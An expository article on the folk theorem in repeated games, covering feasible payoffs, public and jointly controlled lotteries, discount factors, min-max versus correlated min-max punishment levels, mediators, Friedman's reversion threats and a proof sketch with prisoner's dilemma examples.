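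Players can create a lottery themselves. Each picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they reveal their choices simultaneously. An even sum counts as heads and an odd sum as tails. Neither player can bias the result alone, so game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery. However, it requires communication, and Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that antitrust law may forbid competing firms to communicate.

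The more important advantage of a fixed sequence is that everyone sees a deviation at once. If player 1 instead cooperated with probability 2/3 in each round to obtain (10/3, 2), player 2 could only test statistically whether he defects too often. A public lottery also makes deviations visible if everyone sees the draw, because the draw determines what each player should do. A fixed sequence achieves this without a lottery, and Sorin's handbook chapter therefore describes repetition as a way to imitate public lotteries "in a verifiable way".

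The main path in the folk theorem is a single sequence of outcomes rather than a lottery over sequences, because a lottery can leave one player with less than he could secure by defecting. If the players toss a coin once, before the prisoner's dilemma begins, and then play (D, C) forever after heads and (C, D) forever after tails, each expects 2. But after the toss, one of them gets 0 in every round, and he could secure 1 by defecting. If they alternate between (D, C) and (C, D) instead, both average 2, and the player who gets 0 in one round gets 4 in the next.

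### Games with a fixed number of rounds

The players can reach all of F only if the game has no last round, or if finitely many rounds are enough for some other reason. *On Repeated Games with Complete Information* (Sorin, 1986) uses the coordination game above to show why finitely many rounds can fall short. To reach a point on the edge between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the players must get a total payoff of 1 in every round. They can therefore never miscoordinate, so neither of them can randomise. In a game of T rounds, however large T is, they can reach only the T + 1 points on this edge where player 1's average payoff is a multiple of 1/T.

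Adding rounds can also remove payoffs from the feasible set. The payoff (1/2, 1/2) is feasible in two rounds but not in three, where player 1's average on this edge has to be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The set of equilibrium payoffs can lose this point too, since alternating between the two coordinated outcomes is an equilibrium of the two-round game. Feasible payoffs are guaranteed to remain feasible only when the new number of rounds is a multiple of the old one. For example, players can reach any two-round payoff in four or six rounds by repeating the same play. As T grows, the gaps between feasible payoffs shrink like 1/T, so the feasible sets still converge to F.

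Suppose player 1 in this game gets a second copy of the action top, with identical payoffs. This doesn't change the feasible payoffs in a single round, but it makes (1/2, 1/2) feasible in three rounds. In the first round, player 2 plays left and player 1 tosses a coin to choose between the two copies. Either copy gives (1, 0), and player 2 sees which one player 1 chose. After one copy, each player gets 1 in one of the remaining two rounds. After the other, player 2 gets 1 in both. The totals are (2, 1) or (1, 2) with equal probability, so each player's expected total is 1.5, or 1/2 per round. The choice between copies serves as a public lottery, but player 1 controls it and prefers (2, 1), so he would not toss the coin honestly unless something else made him indifferent.

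In some games, the feasible set equals F after only a few rounds. In another of Sorin's examples, player 2 picks a number from 0 to 3, which is player 1's payoff. At the same time, player 1 guesses whether the number is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), and player 2 gets 1 if the guess is right. The hull is a rectangle that contains (3/2, 1). The players cannot achieve this point in a single round, because player 2 gets 1 for certain only if they have settled on low or on high, and then player 1 gets at most 1 or at least 2. In two rounds they can settle on low first and high second, which lets player 1 average anything from 1 to 2 while player 2 still gets 1. Once the feasible set of a finite repetition is convex, it equals F and stays equal to F in all longer repetitions.

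When both players have only two actions, either a single round reaches all of F, as in the dilemma, or no finite number of rounds does, as in the coordination game. Sorin also proved that lengthening a two-player repeated game always makes some new payoff feasible, unless the shorter game already reaches all of F. The feasible set may lose some points when the game gets longer, but if it does, it also gains others.

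### A common discount factor

With discounting, players who share a discount factor δ can reach every payoff in F exactly if they are moderately patient. Sorin showed that δ ≥ 1 − 1/n is enough for n players, so δ ≥ 1/2 is enough for two.

The proof treats the target as a debt. Suppose the players owe themselves an average payoff x. If they obtain y in the current round, the average they still owe from the next round on is the vector x′ that satisfies

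x = (1 − δ)y + δx′.

The players can continue as long as x′ lies in F. The payoffs that independent mixing can produce in one round form a connected set. Werner Fenchel proved that every point in the convex hull of such a set is a weighted average of at most n of its points, one fewer than in Carathéodory's theorem. At least one of these points has a weight of 1/n or more. The current round has weight 1 − δ, which is at most 1/n, so the players can obtain that point now and the remainder x′ is still a weighted average of feasible payoffs. They then repeat the step with x′, and so on forever.

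To show that the bound cannot be lower, Sorin generalises the coordination game to n players. Each player names a player. If all name the same one, that player gets 1, and otherwise everyone gets 0. The vector (1/n, …, 1/n) lies in F, but the players can reach it only if they agree in every round. The player named in the first round then has a discounted average of at least 1 − δ, which is more than 1/n if δ is below 1 − 1/n.

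In the limiting case for two players, δ = 1/2, the rounds have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and player 1's payoff is the sum of the weights of the rounds he wins. Every number between 0 and 1 has a binary expansion, so every division of the unit is possible. With δ = 1/3, the weights are 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on. The players can then reach only a Cantor set of points on the edge between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every segment of that edge contains a gap.

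Sorin's bound allows the players to randomise in each round, and they need slightly more patience if the main path has no randomisation. Fudenberg and Maskin (1991), in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, use a discounted version of the quota rule, in which the players always choose the outcome with the largest remaining weight. If the stage game has m outcomes, the largest weight is at least 1/m, so the rule works whenever δ exceeds 1 − 1/m. By Carathéodory's theorem, m need not exceed n + 1, and Dasgupta and Ghosh note that the resulting bound is exact. In the coordination game, (1/3, 1/3) requires a weight of exactly 1/3 on each of the three payoff vectors. With δ = 0.6, the first round has weight 0.4, so no fixed sequence can produce this point, although two players who mix can still reach it.

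A path with the right average may still give a player low payoffs for a while. Suppose the target is (1/2, 1/2) and δ = 0.6. If player 1 wins the first round, the rule gives the next three to player 2, then two to player 1. After the first round, player 1's discounted average over the remaining rounds is only 1/6, so he would deviate if he could secure more than that. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by replacing the single outcomes in the rule with short cycles, each with an average close to the target. If the players are sufficiently patient, the resulting path has exactly the right discounted average, and the average over the remaining rounds stays within any chosen ε of the target at every point.

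Dasgupta and Ghosh reach the same goal more directly. They look for sets of payoffs they call self-accessible. In such a set, for any target average payoff, the players can play one outcome now so that the average they need from the remaining periods to reach the target is also in the set. They show that a small ball in the interior of F is self-accessible if δ is high enough, and that one can compute how high. For any target in the ball, the players can therefore keep the average they still need in the ball in every period.

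Taking turns can therefore replace the lottery for feasibility, but not in every other respect. *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games* (2010) contains an example in which, without a public lottery, the set of subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs is non-convex for every discount factor. With a public lottery, the set is always convex.

### Players with different discount factors

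The proof that no strategy profile gives payoffs outside the hull fails if the players discount at different rates, because each then gives the same round a different weight. *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) shows that the players can use this difference to trade payoffs over time, with the impatient player getting the good outcomes first and the patient player getting them later.

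In the coordination game, suppose the discount factors are 0.3 for player 1 and 0.9 for player 2. If player 1 wins the first two rounds and player 2 wins all later ones, player 1 gets 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 and player 2 gets 0.9² = 0.81. Their total is 1.72, although their payoffs in any single round add up to at most 1. The gain remains when both are very patient, as long as one is much more patient than the other. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, player 1 can win the first 25 rounds and player 2 the rest, which gives them about 0.93 and 0.78.

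Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested this in a laboratory at Princeton with 204 participants. In their game, each of the two coordinated outcomes gave 6 points to one player and 1 to the other, and miscoordination gave both nothing. They replaced discounting with a probability that the game would continue for a given player after each round. Each pair could chat before the game. Pairs with equal continuation probabilities mostly alternated. In nearly all games with probabilities of 30% and 90%, the impatient player got the high payoff for the first two or three rounds and the patient player got it afterwards. Switching after two rounds maximizes the sum of payoffs in theory. With 30% and 40%, most pairs still alternated, usually starting with the more impatient player, but a substantial fraction traded. The experiment shows that people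 can find these trades when they are allowed to talk, but it provides little evidence about whether they would do so without talking.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, if one may choose the players' discount factors, such trades can extend the payoffs beyond F to every point inside the smallest rectangle that contains all outcomes. In the dilemma, this rectangle is the square where both payoffs lie between 0 and 4. Suppose player 1 has a discount factor of 0.9 and player 2 has one of 0.9999. If they play (D, C) for 50 rounds and then (C, D) forever, each gets about 3.98, compared with 3 from permanent cooperation.

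This plan is feasible but not an equilibrium, because from round 51 on, player 1 gets 0 in every round and could secure 1 by defecting. Lehrer and Pauzner showed that players often cannot sustain a trade that gives everyone enough overall, no matter how patient they are. In an asymmetric dilemma with highest payoffs of 9 and 7, Dasgupta and Ghosh found that (8.9, 6.9) is feasible for some discount factors but is not an equilibrium payoff for any discount factor.

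Unequal discounting also makes it much harder to replace the public lottery with fixed sequences of outcomes. Lehrer and Pauzner assume that the players have a public lottery and suggest that this assumption makes no difference. Salonen and Vartiainen (2008), in *Valuating payoff streams under unequal discount factors*, disproved this by studying two players who allocate an indivisible prize in every round. For some discount factors above 1/2, the set of payoffs they can reach by fixed sequences is totally disconnected, so no path within the set joins two different points. The impatient player's maximum payoff, as a function of the patient player's payoff, jumps in every interval.

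As a result, some points inside the hull become unreachable. Dasgupta and Ghosh show this in the coordination game, and their argument works, for example, with discount factors of 0.99 for player 1 and 0.9 for player 2. The target (0.994, 0.0055) lies in F because its coordinates sum to less than 1. To reach 0.994, player 1 must win all of the first 50 rounds, since failing to win even one of them would lower his payoff by at least 0.0061. But the remaining rounds are worth only 0.9^50, or about 0.0052, to player 2, which is less than 0.0055. No fixed sequence of outcomes can therefore give both players their target payoffs, although a public lottery could.

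None of this affects the uniform equilibrium payoffs, which always lie in F. Finite averages give every round the same weight for every player, so the players cannot gain by trading payoffs between earlier and later rounds. The trades above also depend on when the players switch, and the best time to switch depends on their discount factors. As the horizon grows, the finite averages of the plan with 50 rounds of (D, C) approach (0, 4).

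### Payoffs that are not averages

The characterisation also relies on the players receiving a payoff in every round. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues study Blackwell games, in which a player's payoff can be almost any function of the infinite sequence of outcomes. They assume that payoffs are bounded, that each player has the same finite set of actions after every history, and that the level to which the others can hold a player's payoff is also the same after every history. The equilibrium payoffs then form the convex hull of the individually rational payoffs, apart from a technicality about limits. In an ordinary repeated game, they form the individually rational part of the convex hull of the stage-game payoffs, which can be a much larger set.

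In one example, two players have three actions each, and the payoff for the whole play is (1, 1), (4, −1), (−1, 4) or (0, 0), depending on which outcomes predominate in the long run. Each player can secure 0, so the individually rational part of the convex hull of these payoffs is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3). But of the four possible payoffs, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) are individually rational, so the equilibrium payoffs are only the line segment between them.

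The problem arises at (3, 0), which is the weighted average of (4, −1) and (−1, 4) with weights 4/5 and 1/5. If these were stage payoffs, the players could repeat a five-round cycle in which player 2's one good round made up for her four bad ones. Here each play yields only one payoff vector, so the players would have to choose between two plays by lottery. Once player 2 realises that she will probably get −1, she does better to switch permanently to an action that guarantees her at least 0.

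To obtain a point between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the players can hold a jointly controlled lottery in the first rounds and then follow the play it selects, because neither player can gain by abandoning either play. With average payoffs, a single play can reach any point of F without a lottery, so the two descriptions of the equilibrium payoffs agree.

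## How low the other players can hold one player

A player who can do better by ignoring the others than by following the main path will leave it, whatever they threaten. The folk theorem therefore needs, for each player i, the worst long-run payoff that the others can impose on him. This is the min-max level:

v_i = min over x_−i of ( max over a_i of g_i(a_i, x_−i) )

Here x_−i consists of one mixed action for each of the other players, who draw independently, and a_i is an action of player i.

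In the formula, player i picks the action with the highest expected payoff given the others' probabilities, and the others choose the probabilities that make this highest payoff as low as possible. Player i thus moves second, knowing the probabilities but not the actions that the others will draw. Gossner and Hörner (2006), in *When is the individually rational payoff in a repeated game equal to…*, write that he "correctly foresees" the others' mixed actions and best-replies to them. He doesn't need to randomise, because a mixture of actions never has a higher expected payoff than the best action in it.

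In the dilemma, player 1's best reply is always to defect, which gives him 1 + 3q if player 2 cooperates with probability q. Player 2 minimises this by choosing q = 0, so v_1 = 1.

Only player i's own payoffs appear in the formula for v_i, so holding him to v_i may reduce the punishers' payoffs much more than it reduces his.

### Why the punishers may need to randomise

In matching pennies, each of two players shows one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ.

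| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| **Player 1: tails** | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |

Suppose the min-max level allowed only pure punishments. Player 1 could then match whichever side player 2 shows and get 1, so his level would be 1. Player 2's level would also be 1, since she could always reply with the opposite side. Endriss (2024) similarly notes in *Zero-Sum Games* that with pure actions, a player gets −1 if he goes first and 1 if he goes second.

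Repeated matching pennies has an equilibrium in which both players toss their coins in every round and average 0. If each player's punishment level were 1, the folk theorem would imply that the game has no equilibrium, because the two payoffs sum to zero in every outcome and so no feasible vector gives both players at least 1.

In matching pennies, player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 only by mixing. If player 2 shows heads with probability q, player 1 expects 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Player 1 will choose the larger, which is lowest at q = 1/2, where both are 0. By symmetry, the minmax payoffs are v_1 = v_2 = 0, and (0, 0) is the only feasible vector that gives each player at least that. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, uses this game to show why the definition has to include mixed actions.

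The pure level would be correct if the players could not randomise. A player who knows the opponent's deterministic strategy can predict every move and win every round. The two players cannot both do this, so the deterministic version of the repeated game has no equilibrium. The error is to assume pure punishments when the players are free to mix.

The error is usually smaller. In the earlier coordination game, two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. The harshest pure punishment is B, which leaves the other player 1. If the punisher instead plays A with probability 1/3, the target expects 2 · 1/3 = 2/3 from A and 1 · 2/3 = 2/3 from B, so v_i is 2/3. The stage game has a mixed equilibrium that pays each player exactly 2/3, and the pure level would wrongly exclude that payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with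 Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that mixing often lowers the level, and they consider a theorem that allows mixed punishments substantially stronger. Under discounting, making the punishers indifferent between the actions they must mix takes extra work.

### No equilibrium pays less than the min-max level

Take any strategy profile σ. After any history h, σ prescribes a mixed action for each player other than i. By the definition of v_i, player i has an action whose expected payoff against these mixed actions is at least v_i. Let τ_i be the strategy that plays such an action after every history.

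With τ_i, player i's expected payoff in the next round is at least v_i whatever has happened so far. It is therefore at least v_i in every round, and so is every weighted average of these payoffs:

γ_i(T, τ_i, σ_−i) ≥ v_i for every T.

The same bound holds for discounted averages. An exact equilibrium of a finitely repeated or discounted game must give player i at least v_i, since otherwise he could gain by switching to τ_i.

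If σ is a uniform equilibrium with payoff x, then for every ε > 0 and every long enough horizon T,

v_i ≤ γ_i(T, τ_i, σ_−i) ≤ γ_i(T, σ) + ε.

As T grows, the right-hand side approaches x_i + ε. Since ε can be as small as one likes, x_i is at least v_i.

The strategy τ_i maximises player i's payoff in the current round without accounting for how the others will react. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, against an opponent who cooperates until somebody defects, τ_i defects from the start and earns much less than cooperation would. This doesn't affect the proof, which only needs a lower bound on what player i can get. The bound holds however the others react because it applies after every history.

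The bound also holds for the payoffs player i actually receives, not only for their expected values. Sorin proves this in his handbook chapter using the difference between each stage payoff and its expected value given the history. These differences are bounded, uncorrelated and have mean zero, so by a version of the law of large numbers their average tends to zero with probability one. Since each expected value is at least v_i under τ_i, the lower limit of player i's realised averages is also at least v_i with probability one.

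Player i can play τ_i because he knows the others' strategies and the history, and because the others' draws are independent given that history. The definition of equilibrium assumes that he knows the strategies when he looks for a profitable deviation. Gossner and Hörner point out that perfect monitoring guarantees both the independence and his knowledge of the history, because all players have the same information at every moment.

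The independence holds even if each of the others secretly draws a complete plan before the first round. A history rules out some plans of player 2 and some plans of player 3, but it never rules out a combination of plans that are each consistent with it. So if the two plans were independent at the start, they are still independent given the history. Manea warns that the bound fails when the others condition their actions on correlated private information. If there are at least two of them, they can then coordinate in a way player i can't foresee.

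### Securing a payoff without knowing the others' strategies

Since τ_i relies on knowing the others' probabilities, v_i is not obviously a payoff that player i can guarantee. If he has to choose his own mixed action without knowing theirs, the most he can guarantee is the max-min level:

max over x_i of ( min over a_−i of g_i(x_i, a_−i) )

The max-min level is the highest payoff player i can guarantee by moving first, when the others reply with the actions that minimize i's payoff. Player i does at least as well moving second, so the max-min level is never above the min-max level v_i. In matching pennies with pure actions, the max-min level is −1 and the min-max level is 1.

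When there are two players and both can mix, the two levels are equal by John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. The theorem concerns zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It applies to any two-player game here because both levels depend only on player i's payoffs, so the other player can be treated as if they wanted to minimise those payoffs.

Endriss sketches the proof for two actions each. Let player 1's payoffs be A and B in the top row and C and D in the bottom row. If some cell is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column, pure actions already make the two levels equal. Otherwise, player 1 can choose the probability p of playing top so that his expected payoff is the same in both columns:

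Ap + C(1 − p) = Bp + D(1 − p)

Solving for p shows that this guarantees him

(AD − BC) / (A + D − B − C).

Player 2 can similarly choose her probability of playing left so that player 1 gets the same payoff from both rows. This holds him to the same payoff that he can guarantee himself. In matching pennies the formula gives (1 − 1)/4 = 0, and in the coordination game with payoffs 2 and 1 it gives 2/3.

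In a two-player repeated game, each player can therefore secure his min-max level by playing the same mixed action in every round, without remembering past play or knowing the other player's strategy. In matching pennies, for example, he can toss a coin in each round to choose heads or tails.

### Punishers who share a secret

With three or more players, von Neumann's theorem still applies if one treats the punishers as a single opponent who chooses a joint action. But such an opponent can correlate the individual actions, which independent players cannot. The theorem therefore yields a different level, the correlated min-max level:

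w_i = min over P of ( max over a_i of g_i(a_i, P) )

Here P is any probability distribution over the other players' joint actions. Independent draws are a special case, so w_i is never above v_i.

By the theorem, w_i equals the payoff that player i can guarantee against coordinated opponents. He cannot guarantee more against uncoordinated ones. An appendix to *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests when the world…* (2026) explains why. Once player i commits to a mixed action, the others can minimize his payoff with a pure joint action, which requires no shared randomness. So with three or more players, w_i is what a player can guarantee without knowing the others' strategies, and v_i is what he can secure when he knows the probabilities of their actions and they randomize independently.

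Renault and Tomala give an example in which the levels differ. Player 1 chooses top or bottom (T or B), player 2 left or right (L or R), and player 3 west or east (W or E). Only player 3's payoffs matter for his levels.

| Player 3's action | T, L | T, R | B, L | B, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **W** | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **E** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Players 1 and 2 can hold player 3 to 0 by playing T and L, since he then gets 0 from W and −1 from E. They cannot hold him lower if they randomize independently. Suppose player 2 plays L with probability q. If q is at most 1/2, player 3 can play E, which gives him (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q against T and 0 against B. If q is above 1/2, he can play W, which gives him 1 − q against T and q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 against B. These payoffs are all at least 0, so player 3 can get at least 0 however player 1 mixes, and v_3 = 0.

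Now suppose that players 1 and 2 see a fair coin toss that player 3 cannot see. They play T and L after heads and B and R after tails. Player 3's expected payoff is then (0 − 1)/2 = −1/2 from W and (−1 + 0)/2 = −1/2 from E. He can guarantee an expected payoff of at least −1/2 by playing W and E with equal probability, because his expected payoffs in the four columns are then −1/2, 1, 1/2 and −1/2. So w_3 = −1/2.

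If players 1 and 2 toss separate coins instead, they play either T and R or B and L half the time. Player 3 then expects 1/4 from W, more than he would get if they played T and L.

Repetition can supply the missing coordination for feasible payoffs, but not for punishment. Players 1 and 2 could play T and L in odd rounds and B and R in even rounds, but player 3 can also count rounds, so he plays W in odd rounds and E in even rounds and gets 0 every time. A public lottery fails too, because player 3 sees its outcome. The correlated punishment works only if the target cannot see the coordination, unlike play on the main path, which needs coordination that everybody can see. The folk theorem therefore uses correlated distributions for the feasible set and independent mixing for the punishment level.

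### How much the secret is worth

In the duenna game, which Gossner and Hörner use as their main example, two lovers want to meet at a bridge or a cottage, and a chaperone, the duenna, wants to prevent it. The lovers cannot communicate. They succeed only if they choose the same place and she chooses the other one. If they independently choose the bridge with probabilities x and y, the duenna goes wherever a meeting is more likely, so they succeed with the smaller of the probabilities xy and (1 − x)(1 − y). The product of these is x(1 − x) · y(1 − y), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. If both lovers could see a coin toss hidden from the duenna, they could meet half of the time.

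Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, analyses an equivalent game with three pennies and calculates what happens if the lone player has to commit first. In the duenna game, the duenna then does best by tossing a coin, and the lovers succeed half of the time by both going to the bridge. They need no secrecy, because she can no longer react to their plan. The duenna therefore halves their chance of meeting, from 1/2 to 1/4, by choosing second.

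Coordination can help the punishers much more when there are more of them and each player has more actions. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) describes games with n players and m actions each in which the punishers succeed with probability 1/m if they coordinate and 1/m^(n−1) if they randomize independently. With five players and ten actions, these probabilities are 1/10 and 1/10,000. Their ratio, m^(n−2), is the largest possible ratio between the coordinated and independent payoffs when the punishers' common payoff is never negative.

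*The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2019) shows how independent punishers can imitate a coordinated plan by playing rare actions more often than the plan does. Suppose the plan is for two punishers to play (A, A) with probability 1% and (B, B) otherwise. If each independently plays A with probability of about 7%, (A, A) comes up about 0.5% of the time, half as often as in the plan, and (B, B) about 86% of the time. Matching the plan's frequency for each action can fail badly. If each punisher independently played A with probability 1%, (A, A) would come up only once in ten thousand rounds on average.

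In general, k punishers with m actions each can give every joint action at least m^(1−k) times its probability in the coordinated plan. In the worst case, the target gets his highest stage payoff b with the remaining probability. Hence

v_i ≤ m^(1−k) w_i + (1 − m^(1−k)) b.

For the duenna, who gets −1 if the lovers meet and 0 otherwise, this gives −1/2 · 1/2 + 0 = −1/4, which equals v_i. For Renault and Tomala's example, it gives 1/4, but the true value is 0. Finding v_i exactly is hard in large games with three or more players.

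### The folk theorem with a mediator

Fudenberg and Maskin mention in a footnote that hidden correlation could push a player below v_i, and they exclude it "in keeping with the rest of the literature". If one allows it, the folk theorem still holds, but with w_i in place of v_i. Renault and Tomala add a mediator, who has no stake in the game and no power over the players. Before each round, the mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and after the round, each player privately reports what they observed. The equilibria of this extended game are called communication equilibria. With perfect monitoring, their payoffs are exactly the feasible vectors that give every player i at least w_i.

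The feasible set stays the same because the mediator cannot produce outcomes outside the stage game. However, the mediator can toss the hidden coin, which lets the other players correlate their actions when they punish a player. That player can still best-reply to what he expects the others to do given his own information, but this secures only w_i, so the lower bound on his payoff falls to that level.

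In Renault and Tomala's example, the payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 0, −1) at T, L and E, (0, 1, −1) at B, R and W, and (0, 0, 0) at T, L and W. If the players repeat a cycle of one round each of the first two outcomes and two rounds of the third, they average (1/4, 1/4, −1/2). The min-max levels of players 1 and 2 are 0, with or without correlation. The average is an equilibrium payoff only if there is a mediator, because otherwise player 3 could secure 0 by best-replying in every round. A mediator can respond to any deviation by player 3 by directing the others to play T and L or B and R at random forever.

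The players don't need such an elaborate mediator. Sorin compares devices that send signals before every round with one that sends a signal only once, before the game begins, and finds that all of them give the same set of equilibrium payoffs. In the example, it would be enough to give players 1 and 2 the same infinite list of coin tosses and keep it from player 3. During a punishment, players 1 and 2 use a new entry each round, so player 3 learns the old entries from their actions but never the next one. Players can sometimes acquire a shared secret without any device if they observe past actions imperfectly.

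With two players, w_i equals v_i, so no mediator can enlarge the set of uniform equilibrium payoffs under perfect monitoring.

### Reverting to an equilibrium of the stage game

Players can also threaten a deviator with a simpler punishment than min-max. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, considered strategies in which players follow an agreed path until someone deviates and then play an equilibrium of the stage game forever. If this equilibrium gives each player i a payoff of e_i, the threat supports every feasible payoff vector that gives each player more than e_i, provided the players are patient enough. When payoffs are long-run averages, it is enough for each player to get at least e_i.

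The threat of reverting to a stage-game equilibrium is never harsher than the min-max punishment. In such an equilibrium, player i plays a best reply to the independent mixed actions of the others, so player i's equilibrium payoff e_i is at least v_i. If the stage game has several equilibria, the players can revert to the one that is worst for whoever deviated, but even that equilibrium may give a deviating player i a payoff well above v_i.

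In the dilemma the two threats are equally strong, because mutual defection gives both players their min-max level of 1. If we add a third action, P, a player who chooses it gets −1, and the other player gets 0, or −1 if he also chooses P.

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D | Player 2: P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | (3, 3) | (0, 4) | (0, −1) |
| **Player 1: D** | (4, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, −1) |
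| **Player 1: P** | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Defecting always pays more than P, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium of the stage game. But each player can now use P to hold the other to 0. Friedman's threat supports the feasible vectors that give both players more than 1, which cover an area of 16/3. The min-max threat supports all those that give both players at least 0, which cover an area of 12. Friedman's threat therefore yields only 4/9 of the equilibrium payoffs, by area. It cannot support (3.5, 0.5), for example, because player 2 would deviate to bring about mutual defection, which pays 1 instead of 0.5.

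Fudenberg and Maskin give the example of a market in which two firms choose how much to produce. Suppose each unit costs 1 to make and sells for 13 minus the total quantity. In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm produces 4 units and earns 16. In the Stackelberg outcome, where one firm commits to its quantity first, the leader produces 6 and earns 18, and the follower produces 3 and earns 9. The follower earns less than 16, so Friedman's theorem does not cover this outcome. The min-max threat can sustain it, because a firm that produces 12 units leaves its rival no way to make a profit, so v_i is 0.

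Friedman's idea is slightly stronger than the example suggests. The follower's quantity is already a best reply to the leader's, so only the leader has to be deterred from deviating. If the firms revert to the one-shot equilibrium after the leader deviates and ignore deviations by the follower, patient firms can sustain the Stackelberg outcome without min-max punishment.

In some games, reverting to the stage-game equilibrium that is worst for player i holds that player to v_i. For example, the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game with payoffs 2 and 1 gives each player v_i. Schulman and Vazirani cite a result by Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller about games in which a team with a common payoff faces a single opponent whose payoff is the exact opposite. In such a game, the team's best independent mixed actions are always part of an equilibrium. The opponent gets v_i in that equilibrium,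 so the team can hold the opponent to this level by playing an equilibrium of the stage game.

Friedman's threats also have the advantage that no player can gain by abandoning the punishment, because the players have reverted to an equilibrium of the stage game. In the dilemma with P, by contrast, the punisher gets −1 in every round and would rather defect.

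## How the proof works and what the theorem allows

No strategy profile has an average payoff outside F, and no equilibrium gives a player less than his min-max level. According to the folk theorem, these are the only restrictions:

**Theorem.** Under perfect monitoring, a payoff vector x is a uniform equilibrium payoff if and only if x lies in F and x_i ≥ v_i for every player i.

This holds for every finite stage game, with any number of players and any payoffs. Renault and Tomala show that a much weaker requirement on a payoff vector x leads to the same set, the feasible and individually rational vectors. The requirement is only that, for every ε > 0, there is some discount factor for which the discounted game has an ε-equilibrium with a payoff within ε of x.

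It remains to construct a uniform equilibrium for every vector that meets both conditions.

### The strategy

Take a vector x in F that gives every player i at least v_i. The players agree on a main path whose average payoffs converge to x. For each player i, they also agree on independent mixed actions with which the others hold i to v_i, and they rank all players in a fixed order. Then they play as follows:

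1. Everyone follows the main path as long as nobody has departed from it.
2. In the first round in which somebody departs, the deviator is the player who did so. If several players depart in the same round, the deviator is the one who ranks first among them.
3. From the next round on, the others draw their actions from the agreed mixed actions, independently in every round and forever. The deviator plays a best reply.

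Because the main path is a fixed sequence and monitoring is perfect, all players notice a deviation in the same round and agree on who deviated. The ranking doesn't affect whether the profile is an equilibrium, since a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player at a time. But a strategy has to prescribe an action after every history, including those in which two players deviate at once. Without a ranking, the punishers might then choose different targets and fail to hold down either one's payoff.

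### How much a deviator can gain

Let b_i be player i's highest payoff in the stage game, and let R_i be the difference between his highest and lowest payoffs. Let d_i(t) be his total payoff on the main path in the first t rounds, minus t·x_i. This is how far his total is above what the path's long-run average would give him, and it is negative when his total is below that amount.

Suppose player i first departs in round t, and the game lasts T rounds. He gets the path's payoffs before round t, at most b_i in round t, and an expected payoff of at most v_i in each of the T − t rounds after that. Subtracting what the path would have paid him over all T rounds gives an upper bound on his total gain:

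[b_i − g_i(a_t)] − (T − t)(x_i − v_i) + [d_i(t) − d_i(T)]

The first bracket is the immediate gain from deviating, which is at most R_i. The middle term is the effect of the punishment, which never helps the deviator because x_i is at least v_i. The last bracket is what he can gain by timing his deviation. He gains most if he deviates just after the path has given him high payoffs and his payoff is compared with the path's at a horizon where the path has given him low ones.

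How large the timing gain can be depends on the path. If the players always choose the outcome furthest below its quota, no outcome is ever a full round above its quota, and at most m − 1 of the m outcomes can be above theirs at once. At any time, fewer than m − 1 rounds have therefore gone to the wrong outcome, and each of them changes player i's total by at most R_i. So d_i(t) always lies between −(m − 1)R_i and (m − 1)R_i, and the timing gain is at most 2(m − 1)R_i. Together with the immediate gain, this gives

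average gain ≤ (2m − 1)R_i / T.

The bound doesn't depend on when player i departs or on what he does afterwards. If he chooses when to depart at random, his expected gain is an average of gains that all satisfy the bound. A single T_0 therefore works for all deviations, and since the path's averages converge to x, the profile is a uniform equilibrium with payoff x.

The path never needs more than n + 1 outcomes, so (2n + 1)R_i/ε rounds are always enough. In the dilemma, R_i is 4 and n is 2, so 2000 rounds are enough for every payoff vector in the equilibrium set when ε = 0.01.

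The proof in Sorin's handbook chapter relies on a uniform bound on the total gain from deviating. This bound holds for cycles and for the quota rule, but not for every path with the right long-run average. If the path's fluctuations grow like √t, the total gain from a well-timed deviation may grow without bound. The theorem still holds because the averages converge, so d_i(t) grows more slowly than t and the average gain tends to zero.

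### The equilibrium set of the prisoner's dilemma

In the dilemma, both min-max levels are 1. The equilibrium payoffs are therefore the part of the parallelogram in which both players get at least 1, a quadrilateral with corners (1, 1), (11/3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 11/3). This region covers two thirds of the feasible set. The theorem excludes only the two triangles near (4, 0) and (0, 4).

The earlier cycle of (C, C), (C, C), (D, C) pays (10/3, 2), which lies inside the quadrilateral. To punish a deviator, the other player defects forever. Player 1 can gain at most one unit, by defecting in the last round when he is supposed to cooperate. Player 2 can do slightly better by defecting in the second round of a cycle, just before the round in which she would get nothing:

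| Player 2's payoff in round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the main path | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| If she defects from round 2 on | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total gain so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

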